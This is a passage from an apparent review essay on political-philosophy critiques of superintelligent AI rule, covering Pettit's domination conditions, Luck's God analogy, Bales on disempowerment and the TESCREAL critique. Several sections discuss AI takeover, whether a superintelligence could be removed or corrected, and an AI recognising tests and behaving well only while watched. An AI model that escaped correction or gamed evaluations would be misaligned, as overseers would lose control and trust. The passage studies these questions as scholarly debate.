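Carrico describes democracy as a never-ending struggle to give people a say in the decisions that affect them, and denies that it aims at an ideal order that someone could know in advance. If he is right, a machine that worked out exactly what voters would choose, and then did it, would produce the right laws but not a democracy.

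### Pettit's three conditions for domination

Sparrow's argument starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if people are lucky, intelligent machines might decide to keep them as pets. Steve Wozniak, an Apple co-founder, has said he would like that. Sparrow thinks it would be a disaster, even if the machines looked after people well.

Luck (2024) argues in *Freedom, AI and God* that this disagreement matters because, if life under a friendly superintelligence would be bad, people can decide against building one without first estimating how likely it is to kill them. People board planes although some crash, because the best outcome, arriving safely, is worth the small risk. If the best possible outcome were that hijackers seized the plane and released everyone after a few traumatic days, nobody would need to know the odds before refusing to board.

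Sparrow borrows his account of freedom from Philip Pettit, the leading contemporary theorist of republicanism. (The name refers to a tradition in political thought and has nothing to do with the American party.) On this account, you aren't free just because nobody is stopping you. You are free only if nobody could stop you at will. In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit wrote that one party dominates another to the extent that:

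1. it is able to interfere with the other,
2. it can do so arbitrarily, and
3. the interference would affect choices that are open to the other.

These conditions concern what the powerful party can do. Pettit's example is a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it pleases. The horse seems free, but the rider holds the reins and could pull them at any moment. Similarly, a slave with an indulgent master may do as he likes for his whole life and still be a slave. Pettit distinguishes merely escaping interference, perhaps because "the powers that be quite like you", from being more or less invulnerable to it.

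The most important word in Pettit's definition of domination is "arbitrary". Democratic states constantly interfere with people, by taxing them and locking some of them up, and Pettit doesn't want to conclude that every state enslaves its citizens. In 1997 he called interference arbitrary if the powerful party can choose it at will and nothing forces it to track the interests of the people affected, as they see them. By 2012 he was describing the relevant kind of interference as "uncontrolled by the person on the receiving end". The later standard is harder for a machine to meet, since a machine might track people's interests perfectly without their having any control over it.

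### A kind AI, one that consults and one that people can remove

Suppose a city wants to dam its river, and a superintelligence with supreme power thinks the dam is a mistake.

The AI in the first design is merely benevolent. It lets the city build the dam because it thinks people should make their own mistakes. The city gets its way, but all three conditions still hold: the AI could have stopped the dam, the choice was one the city was in a position to make, and nobody except the AI controlled whether it would interfere. Sparrow concludes that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Arguments that power wouldn't corrupt a machine don't answer this objection, because they concern how the machine would use its power, and Sparrow objects to its having that power at all. The objection also applies if, as Bostrom imagined, people hardly notice the machine from day to day, because it could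 still interfere.

Sparrow considers an AI that can't act against human interests because its makers designed it never to want to. He agrees that this would preserve freedom, but doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and fears that fixed goals would lock in any error about what human interests are. He also wonders whether something with such limits would count as an agent at all. Luck answers this last worry well by pointing out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture an innocent child for fun, and nobody thinks this stops them from being agents. Sparrow's practical doubts are more serious. Pettit's 2012 wording raises a further problem, because the city doesn't control the hardwired AI either. At most, the engineers once controlled it, and the city has to live with their choices.

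In the second design, the AI holds hearings about the dam, explains its concerns and then does what the city decides. Sparrow grants that people can use AI this way in many circumstances, as an executive that carries out their decisions. But he says a government must be "hostage to reason", meaning that it has to justify itself to citizens, and they must be able to check its power if its reasons don't convince them. This AI meets only the first requirement, because it could have ignored the city's decision and the city would have had no recourse. CEV falls short even of this design, because it consults computer models of people instead of the people themselves and doesn't disclose its reasoning.

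With the third design, people can vote the AI out of power, and the vote takes effect. The AI can still interfere in the city's choices, and it might block the dam, much as a national government might. But the second condition no longer holds, because the people subject to the AI's power control it. If such an AI is possible, Sparrow's argument gives no reason to fear it. Bentham's Bulldog has something like this in mind when he says that an early handoff should be reversible.

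Sparrow doubts that people could limit a superintelligence's power. The literature on superintelligence assumes that such a machine could thwart any attempt to do so, which is why its writers want the machine to be friendly. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, develops this doubt by comparing a superintelligent authority with an independent central bank. Legislators can change the bank's mandate, and occasionally do. They might have the same formal power over a superintelligence, but a right of override is of little use if nobody can exercise it in practice. When an institution dominates people, the usual republican remedy is to redesign it, for instance by restricting its mandate or replacing its officials. Rost argues that this remedy cannot work if the domination comes from the gap in ability. His argument concerns an authority with a limited mandate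 under a constitution, so the problem would presumably be worse with a superintelligence that had final authority over everything.

A removable superintelligence might also step down because it wants to. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it or shut it down. Rost describes a corrigible superintelligence as accepting constraints that it could overcome, and sees three ways to get one. It might value the constraints, its architecture might make escape impossible, or it might be too weak to escape. He adds that it might reason its way to accepting correction, but this may be only a version of valuing the constraints. Nobody has demonstrated an inescapable architecture at this level of ability, and being too weak to escape contradicts the assumption that the AI is a superintelligence. That leaves an AI that obeys the voters because of its own values, so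 they depend on its goodwill, as they did under the first design. The third design is stable only if something besides the AI's character enforces the vote. Rost suggests having several AIs check one another.

Rost also thinks that Pettit's theory was never meant for this case. To contest a decision, people have to be able to tell when it is arbitrary, and they may not be able to if they can't follow the reasoning behind it. Rost considers the objection that he has rigged the result by applying tests from democratic theory to something that, by definition, nobody can understand. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks largely pass the accountability test. This shows that not every institution fails the tests, but not that a superintelligence ever had a chance of passing them.

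*The Veto Variable* (2026) uses Pettit's distinction to argue that when people have a working veto and never use it, what matters is why they don't use it, or "whose work the idleness is". They may be content with the AI's decisions, or the AI may have arranged things so that they never object. An AI that cares only about human welfare would have no reason to prefer one to the other. The paper also notes that a human veto usable at any time for any reason is itself arbitrary power over the AI. If AIs are the kind of being that non-domination protects, the third design frees people by dominating the AI. The paper sets aside whether AIs are that kind of being, but anyone who wants votes for digital minds has to address that question.

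Some defenders would deny that the conditions for domination apply. Gravity limits everyone's choices but dominates nobody, because it doesn't choose anything, and Pettit's later work specifies that a dominating party must be able to interfere intentionally. Yudkowsky wanted the rules of life under CEV to resemble the behavior of nature, and he preferred to call his machine an optimization process. This reply would be somewhat persuasive if the machine set a few rules once and then stopped making decisions. But unlike gravity, a machine that watches the world and decides when to intervene has discretion, as a police force does.

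### The eyeball test

Pettit also proposes a quick way to recognize domination, which he calls the eyeball test. Citizens of a republic can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, even if one is rich and the other poor, because neither is at the other's mercy. Sparrow thinks nobody could pass this test with a superintelligence, because people would not be its equals. They would try to please it, as cats and dogs try to please their owners, in case it turned against them.

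This conflates inequality of intelligence with inequality of power. Most people can look a much cleverer neighbor in the eye, provided the neighbor can't do whatever he likes to them. If people really could remove a superintelligence, its intelligence alone would be no reason to bow to it. People can also pass the test for bad reasons. A contented dog can look its owner in the eye even though the owner controls its life, and a very persuasive AI could make its subjects feel entirely at ease. The test is useful when people feel uneasy, but their comfort proves little about who holds the power.

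### Whether the argument would also count against God

Luck accepts most of this but argues that Sparrow's reasoning proves too much. As Luck reconstructs it, people should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them, and therefore should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. Luck then replaces the superintelligence with God and gets an equally good argument that people should want God not to exist.

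The comparison requires only a God with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the friendly AI. This God need never have intervened, as long as intervention is possible. Luck goes through Sparrow's points and finds that each also applies to God. God's benevolence doesn't give people any control over what God does. God might consult humanity before, say, flooding the world, but humanity couldn't overthrow God if it disliked the decision. People can't meet God as an equal either. Anyone who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe God does, must therefore reject one of the premises.

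Luck also points to a passage where Pettit wonders whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain the republic he describes. Luck suggests that Pettit's own intuitions may favor powerful machines, but allows that the phrase may be only rhetorical, which it probably is. Pettit worries that people may not be good enough to run a republic. That doesn't mean he would want one godlike creature to rule over people who can't remove it.

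The God argument has no force against someone who willingly accepts its conclusion, as a committed republican might. The comparison is also imperfect because people can choose whether to build a superintelligence but not whether God exists. Someone might be glad to live in a universe with a good God and still think it reckless to build a substitute. A believer also has a guarantee of God's goodness that no engineer could give for a superintelligence, because Luck borrows a definition of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne on which perfect goodness follows from knowing everything and being perfectly free.

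Another of Luck's examples avoids some of these difficulties. In it, a distant alien civilization could interfere in human life whenever it liked, but is so wise and benevolent that it would do so only when that was right. It would dominate humanity on Pettit's account, yet it seems petty to wish that it didn't exist. This shows fairly convincingly that freedom from domination isn't the only thing people should care about. But the aliens already have lives of their own, which is a reason to be glad they exist despite their power, and that reason doesn't apply to a superintelligence that nobody has built.

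### Maximal and optimal freedom

Luck rejects the first premise, that people should want to be free. He asks the reader to compare two futures. In the first, humanity builds a friendly superintelligence that can't act against human interests. Despite its efforts, the technologies it helps create make people extremely decadent. They become afraid of losing their luxuries and decide to attack any alien civilization that has a superintelligence or might soon get one. In time they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. The second future begins the same way, except that this superintelligence can act against human interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack.

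Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though the AI in it dominates people. He concludes that people should want to be optimally free, not maximally free, with as much freedom as possible while still allowing interference for the right reasons. He doesn't want interference to prevent every wrong. He thinks stepping in whenever a parent scolds a child a little too harshly would be a mistake, but stepping in when a parent is burning a child with a cigarette would be right. A superintelligence would have to weigh the harm against the loss of freedom, and he expects it to do this better than people can.

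His preference for the second future is hard to reject, but it may not require giving up much of Pettit's theory. The victims in the first future lose their freedom as well as their lives, so a republican who cares about everyone's freedom could favor stopping the attack. Republicans already accept laws against murder, because a law doesn't dominate the people who control it.

The story also assumes that the AI is right and the people are wrong. If people were instead building defenses against a real threat, and the AI mistook this for aggression and crushed them, it would have been much better to have a removable AI. Comparing the two kinds of AI therefore requires knowing how often each side goes wrong. For example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that humanity plans an atrocity and a 10 percent chance that the AI plans an equally bad one, never both, and that either side would stop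 the other if it could. If nobody can remove the AI, only its atrocity can happen, and if people can remove it, only theirs can, so the chance of an atrocity is 10 percent either way. Luck's preference is justified only if the AI's judgment is more reliable than the public's. He states this condition himself, saying that the loss of freedom is acceptable only under the right kind of agent, and he isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be one.

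*There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"* (Koutsakis and Giannakaki, 2024) objects to Luck's conclusion. It calls the idea of being "rightly dominated" highly problematic if people understand how the superintelligence works, and even more problematic if they don't. The second case is harder for Luck because people who don't understand the machine would have to judge from its behavior whether it was the right kind of agent, and if they judged wrongly they couldn't take their freedom back.

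Luck has still found a real drawback of non-domination. Any check strong enough to protect people from a bad ruler also lets them overrule a good one that is trying to stop them from doing something terrible. If people can always remove the AI, they can remove it the day before they attack the aliens. They could ban such attacks in a constitution, but a decadent public could repeal the ban. If they made the ban impossible to repeal and gave an AI the power to enforce it, later generations would have no control over that AI.

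CEV complicates the choice between the two futures. Luck's first AI serves people's interests as they are after decadence has corrupted them. A machine following CEV would work out what those people would want if they were more the people they wished they were, and might well conclude that they would want it to stop the attack. It would then overrule them while claiming to serve them, which is what Hughes finds sinister, though in this case most people would probably side with the machine.

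### The comparison with parents

Luck draws support from parenting. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argued in 2021 that parents should be able to dominate their children. Preventing this domination would require removing parents' ability to use power over their children, with impunity, in ways that don't serve the children's interests. Gheaus thinks this would sacrifice more important things, such as adequate care and intimacy. By her standard, children should be raised in the least dominating way that still provides these. Luck sees the same pattern in his own view, where people would be as free as they can be given that something rightly dominates them.

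He limits the comparison with parenting by acknowledging that children are vulnerable in ways adults are not, and he declines to argue that humanity is too immature to govern itself. He wants only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. The example shows this, but it gives less support to the claim that dominating adults is permissible. Parenting is also a poor model for a superintelligence because parents' power normally ends when their children grow up, and courts and social workers can take a child away from a parent who uses cigarettes as punishment. A superintelligence with final authority has nobody above it and no set time when its power ends.

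The first gap would matter less if machine rule were temporary. Yudkowsky hoped that CEV would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", and he mentions parents and children as a dangerous exception to his rule against overriding people for their own good. But the comparison works only if humanity really is like a child, a premise Luck refuses to defend. Colonial governments said the same about the people they ruled. That doesn't make the premise false for a superintelligence, since the gap in ability would be real, but it is a reason to be careful about who decides when humanity is ready to govern itself.

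### Domination and other ways of losing power

Sparrow and Luck both write as though the main loss would be freedom in Pettit's sense. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three losses that can occur separately. Bales defines domination as illegitimate power over people, incapacitation as the loss of people's ability to build good lives for themselves, and disenfranchisement as humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilization.

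Power over someone needn't be domination. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honorable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players have consented, and the coach uses the power to develop their skills and careers, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Allen also points to a view on which power over people is domination unless someone exercises it for their benefit. On that view a benevolent superintelligence wouldn't dominate anyone, so Sparrow's conclusion depends on choosing Pettit's account instead. The coach example fits Pettit's account fairly well, since players can usually quit the team, while the subjects of a world ruler have nowhere else to go.

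A benevolent AI looks best on the question of incapacitation, the loss of people's ability to achieve things. Gaining power over someone necessarily takes something from them, but one person can become able to achieve more without anyone else becoming less able. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more than before, and so can everyone who would have died of it. A kind superintelligence could likewise leave people far more capable of living good lives than they are now, while dominating them completely in Pettit's sense. Many people would gladly accept that exchange. Sparrow thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular to justify it, and defenders expect them to be.

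Disenfranchisement is much harder for a sovereign superintelligence to avoid. Bales thinks it becomes more likely when AIs have goals that span long periods and large areas, and a sovereign that looks after the world has such goals by design. He describes a future in which humans keep most of Earth's resources and build a flourishing society there, while AIs use the rest of the Milky Way for their own civilization. People in that society might be as happy and free as anyone has ever been, but they would have no say in the AIs' civilization. This is close to the compromise in which Bentham's Bulldog would leave humans the solar system. Bales notes that a similar arrangement, once in place, might be just if the AIs had moral status and outnumbered humans. He denies that this makes it desirable now, while people can still decide whether to create such AIs.

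Most of Bales's predictions concern AIs that don't care about human flourishing, so they don't carry over directly to a friendly one. He agrees with Sparrow that very powerful AIs would plausibly dominate people even if they never used their power, but he thinks a group of AIs could avoid this by building institutions that limit what any of them can do to humans. People would then depend on those institutions rather than on a single machine's goodwill. Citizens are already in a somewhat similar position, since none of them could overpower the police alone and they rely on courts to restrain the police. The difference is that citizens also staff the courts and the police, and together they could overthrow both.

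## The TESCREAL critique of superintelligence as an ideology with eugenic roots

Hughes and Sparrow worry about the power a superintelligence would have over people, while the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres ask why anyone wanted to build one. Gebru founded DAIR, a research institute meant to counter the influence of large technology companies on AI. Torres spent years in the movement the two now criticize. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build a superintelligence to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. They argue that the eugenicists' prejudices are still widespread among the people pursuing this goal, and that these people use the language of safety to avoid answering for the harm they do.

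Gebru and Torres write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that could do nearly any intellectual task, and complain that its builders can't agree on what it is. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while another definition requires only that a machine match a well-educated person. A company can want to build either kind to sell it, with no plan to put it in charge of anything, so only part of the critique applies to a superintelligence that rules.

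### The seven ideologies

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements and beliefs:

- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to become smarter, healthier and longer-lived, until they are as different from today's humans as those are from their distant ancestors.
- Extropianism was a libertarian branch of transhumanism, active from 1988, that hoped for unlimited growth in intelligence and lifespan.
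- Singularitarianism is the belief in a coming Singularity, a point at which greater-than-human intelligence transforms the world beyond anyone's ability to foresee.
- Cosmism, in the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's modern version, looks forward to humans merging with machines, spreading through space and re-engineering the universe.
- Rationalism here means the community around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, which tries to reason with less bias.
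- Effective altruism is a movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources, using evidence and calculation.
- Longtermism gives great moral weight to the effects of present actions on the far future.

Torres explained the acronym in a 2023 conversation with Gebru, published by Truthdig as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* While drafting their paper, the two kept having to list several ideologies after each person's name, which made the sentences unmanageable. Bostrom alone had ties to nearly all seven. Torres regards transhumanism as the backbone of the bundle and longtermism as what unites the others in one view of what the future should be.

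### From Galton to the AI companies

The history begins with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Eugenicists wanted people they considered fit to have more children and people they considered unfit to have fewer. California began sterilizing people by force in 1909, and Nazi Germany later used the state's program as a template. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of the paper, traces this history to the biologist Julian Huxley, who in 1957 popularized the word "transhumanism" for the idea that the human species could transcend itself. Two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society.

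Selective breeding takes many generations. Once genetic engineering seemed able to change people within a single generation, enthusiasts could offer improvement as a personal choice instead of a state program. Gebru and Torres call this a second wave of eugenics, which they say includes modern transhumanism. Torres says the label is uncontroversial, since even sympathetic writers speak of "liberal eugenics". But Torres doubts that liberal eugenics would stay liberal in practice.

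The later movements also shared members. Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement of the 1990s, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and helped found longtermism. Yudkowsky was an active Extropian before he founded the Singularity Institute and LessWrong. Most of the vocabulary used to describe a machine ruler comes from these two men.

Money also linked the TESCREAL movements to AI developers. The investor Peter Thiel gave the Singularity Institute more than $1.6 million and backed the AI company DeepMind after its founders approached him in connection with the institute's 2010 conference. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding in 2021, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, then the best-known effective altruist donor.

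Gebru and Torres argue that old prejudices survived as well. They cite 1996 messages from an Extropian mailing list in which leading members ranked races by intelligence. They also cite a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested on people, which subtracted points for an IQ of 100 and awarded them only above 120. Their third example is Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which also introduced the singleton. It lists "dysgenic pressures" among the dangers, meaning the fear that less intelligent people will have more children than intelligent ones. Bostrom added that evolution was too slow for this to matter before other developments overtook it, so the passage is better evidence that he found the eugenicists' question a natural one to ask than that he wanted anyone to act on the fear.

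### Utopia, apocalypse and present harms

The ideologies in the bundle share a hope for the future as well as a history. In the future that Gebru and Torres describe, people become digital, live indefinitely and spread across the universe in enormous numbers. Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10^58 digital people. With a number that large, almost any effect on the far future outweighs everything else. If a donor could reduce the risk of extinction by one part in 10^40, the expected gain would be 10^58 × 10^−40 = 10^18 lives, more than a hundred million times the number of people now alive. Torres contrasts the 10^58 with the 1.3 billion people who live in poverty today.

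AGI is the means to this future. If its builders get it right, it cures aging and settles space, and if they get it wrong, all that value is lost. Gebru and Torres call the utopia and the apocalypse two sides of the same coin, because both give the same people a reason to build AGI: they want the utopia, and the danger means that nobody less careful should be trusted with the work. Gebru thinks this explains why Elon Musk, in her telling, warns of catastrophe whenever someone else controls the leading company and then starts his own.

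The last part of the argument concerns the harm these companies do while they pursue superintelligence. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labeling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters, and some suffered lasting psychological damage. A startup that translated Ethiopian languages lost investors who thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the big companies' models performed poorly in those languages. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the paper's complaint is that a company can call itself a safety organization while it makes unsafe products and centralizes power. Any harm to a few thousand workers looks negligible when weighed against 10^58 lives.

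That comparison might tempt a company to neglect its workers, but the low wages don't depend on it, since firms in many industries underpay distant contractors without any theory about the far future. To show that the ideology is to blame, Gebru and Torres would need cases where it changed what a company did. The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI is a stronger case than the wages, because both set out to build AGI and some of their early money came from people who thought AGI would decide humanity's fate.

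### A machine with no defined task

The paper's engineering argument doesn't depend on its claim about eugenic roots. Engineers test a system against the job it is supposed to do. Suppose a program identifies diseased cassava plants, and testers show it 1,000 photographs of leaves from the farms where people will use it. If it gets 950 right, a farmer knows roughly how far to trust it on those farms. Someone who wants to use it on maize can run another test. But if a machine is supposed to do any task in any circumstances, nobody can draw up a representative set of test cases, because nobody can define the range of tasks and circumstances the set should represent.

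Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should stop trying to build an all-knowing system and work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. One of their examples of what goes wrong otherwise is Galactica, a model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarize papers and solve math problems, among other tasks. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had produced authoritative-sounding nonsense with it. But summarizing a paper is a fairly well-defined task that Meta could have tested, so the failure seems to have come more from too little testing than from the system being impossible to test.

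As a middle way, a hospital can test a general-purpose model on reading X-rays and use it only for that. The test result would be valid only for X-rays. This answers much of the objection for an ordinary product, but it means giving up the claim that the product is safe for every use.

It does not help with a sovereign superintelligence, because the job of looking after the world is so vaguely specified. Bentham's Bulldog would try AIs out on lower-stakes work first, but by the logic of the cassava test, success at running a company is evidence only of the ability to run companies. The decisions that matter most would be new, and the AI could not practice them on another world first. Human presidents don't pass a representative test either, but countries limit their powers and replace them every few years, which they could not do with a sovereign superintelligence.

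Some researchers on the other side of this dispute have reached a similar conclusion about testing. Gebru laments in the Truthdig conversation that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, had gone into "full-blown Doomer mode". Yet Cohen, Kolt and Bengio, writing in *Science* with others, urge governments to prepare for AI systems that nobody can safely test. They worry that a very capable system could recognize a test and behave well until it is over, whereas Gebru and Torres think testing fails because the task is undefined. Both problems would apply to a superintelligence told to govern the world.

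### Which parts apply to a machine ruler

The complaints about wages, energy and stolen data are about how companies make AI now. They would be just as serious if every company wanted only to build a better search engine, and a company could in principle build a superintelligent ruler with well-paid workers and solar power. These complaints support regulating the AI industry, as Gebru wants, but they are not objections to being ruled by a machine.

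How future people are counted matters much more for a ruler than for a company. A ruler that counted every possible future person equally would give the 8 billion people now alive less than one part in 10^48 of its concern. It might treat them well if that were useful, but almost any gain for the future could outweigh their interests. Torres left longtermism partly because of reading about utopian movements that turned violent. In Torres's account, these movements combined a vision of paradise with the belief that the end justifies the means, and a machine that could carry out such a plan would be more dangerous than a party that could only attempt it. Under CEV, by contrast, future people would count only as much as the living would want them to on reflection.

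Jaiswal raises a different doubt about the hope that a superintelligence will fix the world. She argues that hunger and war don't persist merely because nobody is clever enough to end them, and that ending them requires people to collaborate. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* makes a related point about "up wing" thought, which looks to technology, and to intelligence in particular, for a way out of political and ethical disputes. It describes this outlook as an attempt to leave behind the quarrel between left and right.

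This is a good objection to an oracle, since a machine that only gives advice can't make anyone take it, but it is a weaker objection to a singleton. Bostrom's argument for a singleton started from problems that rivals can't solve because they don't trust each other, so he and Jaiswal agree that cooperation is lacking. They disagree over whether anyone should impose it by force. If a ruler ended a dispute by overruling one side, the disagreement about values would remain.

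### Replies from inside and outside the bundle

James Hughes, a transhumanist who compared rule by Friendly AI to enlightened despotism, published a reply with Eli Sennesh in 2023 to Gebru and Torres's early statements of the TESCREAL idea. Hughes and Sennesh called the idea a conspiracy theory in which a cabal of Silicon Valley elites promotes a toxic bundle of philosophies. They argued that the label is an excuse for lazy scholarship because it treats a complicated set of ideas as a single thing, which lets critics find something ugly in one part and condemn the rest for it. They wanted a left-wing futurism that would correct the flaws in these philosophies and keep what was liberating in them.

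Hughes is a good counterexample, since he shares the transhumanists' hopes for the human body but rejects government by machine. But the word "conspiracy" goes too far. Gebru and Torres rely on public records of who founded, joined and paid for what, and a network can be influential without being secret. The charge of guilt by association is fairest when it concerns prejudice. Racist messages on a 1996 mailing list are good evidence about the people who wrote them, but little evidence about someone who took up effective altruism 20 years later to buy malaria nets.

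The most detailed reply is Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a 2024 essay in *Asterisk*. Brennan thinks the concept is useful for one purpose, which is helping outsiders follow Silicon Valley's quarrels about AI. The people in these quarrels tend to assume that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Similarly, a medieval peasant who listened to Republicans and Democrats would notice that both sides take voting and free speech for granted, and we could explain this by telling the peasant about liberal democracy.

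But people can share the premises of a debate without sharing a creed. Brennan says Torres writes as if anyone who believes one part of the bundle believes all of it, when many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman. The categories are also uneven. Brennan considers Cosmism a near-synonym of Extropianism, and defines longtermism as the belief that the far future is one of the most important considerations in ethics. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill went much further in 2019, writing that people evaluating actions may often ignore the effects of the first 100 or even 1,000 years. A critic thinking of this stricter version and a defender thinking of the milder one can each believe the other is being dishonest.

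Brennan also denies that people act on calculations about tiny probabilities. According to Brennan, most people who work on AI risk think the danger is large and likely to arrive within decades, and philosophers in the bundle treat the one-in-a-trillion arguments as paradoxes to be solved. But Gebru recalls someone who had been to an effective altruism conference telling her, more than ten years before the Truthdig conversation, that even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence made stopping it the most important task in the world. One anecdote can't establish what a movement believes, but it does show that the argument circulated outside philosophy seminars. Brennan is probably right about what motivates most people in the field now, because an imminent danger to people alive today is reason enough to work on AI risk.

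Brennan then turns to Torres's own politics, which include calls to slow or halt technological innovation and to end economic growth. Brennan replies that premature babies depend on that technology, and that the ban on AI research Torres supports would require the threat of force, just as Yudkowsky's would. These are fair questions for Torres, but the answers wouldn't make AGI testable or a machine ruler accountable. Brennan writes mostly about Torres and hardly discusses two of the paper's main claims, those about eugenics and engineering.

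People who hold TESCREAL views disagree most sharply about whether to build superintelligence at all. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite halt and supports a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that broke it. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying AI will cause deaths. Torres (2023) notes in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile for a while. If both men hold the ideology, then holding it doesn't determine what someone wants done about AI.

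Torres had answered this before Brennan wrote. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres describes "doomers" and "accelerationists" as two schools within one movement, which want the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone on the way there. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper from Gebru's institute, DAIR, quotes Torres as saying that the accelerationists' and effective altruists' visions are "more or less identical". Gebru and Torres also concede that many people working on AGI don't hold these beliefs, and say their claim is about the ideologies that drive the race. Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, restates the historical claim that the race emerged from this movement.

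The answer works as history, since Yudkowsky could help start a race that he later wanted to stop, and a shared vision of the future may explain why both he and Andreessen care so much about AI. It works less well as an account of what these people would do with power. Even among people with the same goal, whether to build the machine matters a great deal, particularly to someone who might die if the accelerationists are wrong. And even if all seven ideologies agreed on digital immortality, they would still disagree about who should govern. The Extropians thought that free individuals and markets should steer the future, which is nearly the opposite of a singleton, and Hughes wants stronger democracies.

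### Inevitability as a source of power

James O'Sullivan, who teaches at University College Cork, focuses more on how the idea of superintelligence serves its promoters than on where it came from. His December 2025 *Noema* essay, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He thinks the idea spreads because a well-funded movement has given it money and access, and denies that it reflects broad agreement among experts. He argues that universities lend their authority to speculation by publishing on AGI timelines, while people stop noticing the automated systems that already do harm.

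On this account, the companies can profit from the idea of a superintelligence without building one. If the public believes that one is coming whatever anyone does, the only question left is who can be trusted to manage its arrival, and the people who have talked about it longest seem the obvious choice. O'Sullivan wants to reopen the earlier question of which kinds of intelligence to build and let the public decide.

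Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, comes to a similar political conclusion in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. He argues that the futures technology billionaires promise, with superintelligent machines and colonies in space, are implausible, and that believing in them makes the billionaires' power look like a service to humanity. If superintelligence is impossible, nobody will ever have to live under one, but Becker's political charge could hold even if it is possible. Powerful people may still be using the prospect of superintelligence to escape scrutiny, and they would have even more to gain from doing so.

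A warning can benefit the person who gives it and still be true. Fire departments, for example, gain funding when people worry about fires. O'Sullivan's argument is therefore poor evidence about whether superintelligence is dangerous or near. It is more persuasive about inevitability, because whether a prediction that something will be built comes true depends partly on whether people believe it. Investors who are sure that a rival will build AGI have a reason to fund it first. But the charge doesn't fit everyone who talks about superintelligence. Yudkowsky, for example, campaigns for an international ban, which implies that people can still choose not to build it.

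The point also affects one argument for machine rule, that some threats will develop too fast for humans to handle. Much of that speed would come from advanced AI itself. If people can still choose how fast to develop it, they should compare handing over power with slowing down, as well as with struggling to manage at full speed.

### What a shared ancestry can show

A bad origin doesn't make an idea false. Galton also pioneered the statistical methods of correlation and regression, partly to study heredity, and medical researchers rightly still use them. Suppose scholars who had never heard of Galton or Huxley had written the CEV proposal word for word. Only the objection about eugenics would disappear, since people subject to the machine would still have no way to remove it and engineers would still be unable to test it.

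Eugenic roots can still be a reason to read a plan for machine rule and check whether any eugenic assumptions survive in it. Eugenicists assumed that they could rank people by a single quality called intelligence, and that those near the top should decide who ought to be born. A plan could contain both assumptions without anyone defending them, because people who have grown up with an idea may not notice it.

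CEV holds up fairly well against this critique because it gives clever people no extra weight, which is hard to reconcile with a scoring system that deducts points for an average IQ. The case for handoff bases authority much more on ability, but Bentham's Bulldog doesn't rank human beings against each other or suggest that less capable people should have fewer children.

Rule by a superintelligence resembles eugenics more closely in what the ruler would decide. If reflective AIs settled distant galaxies, they would choose how many people to create there and what those people would be like. Eugenicists also claimed the authority to shape future generations. There is a very large moral difference, because eugenicists sterilized living people, while an AI filling an empty galaxy need not do anything to existing people. But someone who objects to any small group deciding what kinds of people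 should exist has a reason to object to both, even without knowing the history.

The usual defense of the newer eugenics, that it respects individual choice, is weaker than it looks. A post on Oxford University Press's blog argues that transhumanists stress personal autonomy when they want to distance themselves from the old eugenicists, but stress it less when they explain why a rational person should want to become posthuman. If only one choice is rational, people who refuse it are making a mistake, and respect for their choice starts to look like a temporary courtesy. CEV has a similar weakness, because someone has to define what it means to think "better" before the machine runs. Programmers who valued IQ above everything else could count every vote equally and still write that preference into the definition.

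## The comparison with religious belief in the end times

Gebru and Torres trace the hope for superintelligence to eugenics. Some scholars of religion trace it much further back, to ancient Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world, and skeptics have joked for years about "the rapture of the nerds". People who make this comparison may mean that the idea came from Christianity, that it follows the same story, or that it comforts people in the same way. These claims are separate, because two stories can be alike without one having come from the other. Showing that a belief is comforting also doesn't show that it is false.

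### The Rapture and the Singularity

Millions of American Christians believe in the Rapture, the belief that Jesus will lift living believers off the earth to join him. It is part of their eschatology, their doctrine of the end of history and the final fate of humanity. Ronald Cole-Turner's *The Singularity and the Rapture* (2012) takes its description of the Rapture from *The Late Great Planet Earth*, a very popular 1970 book by Hal Lindsey and Carole Carlson.

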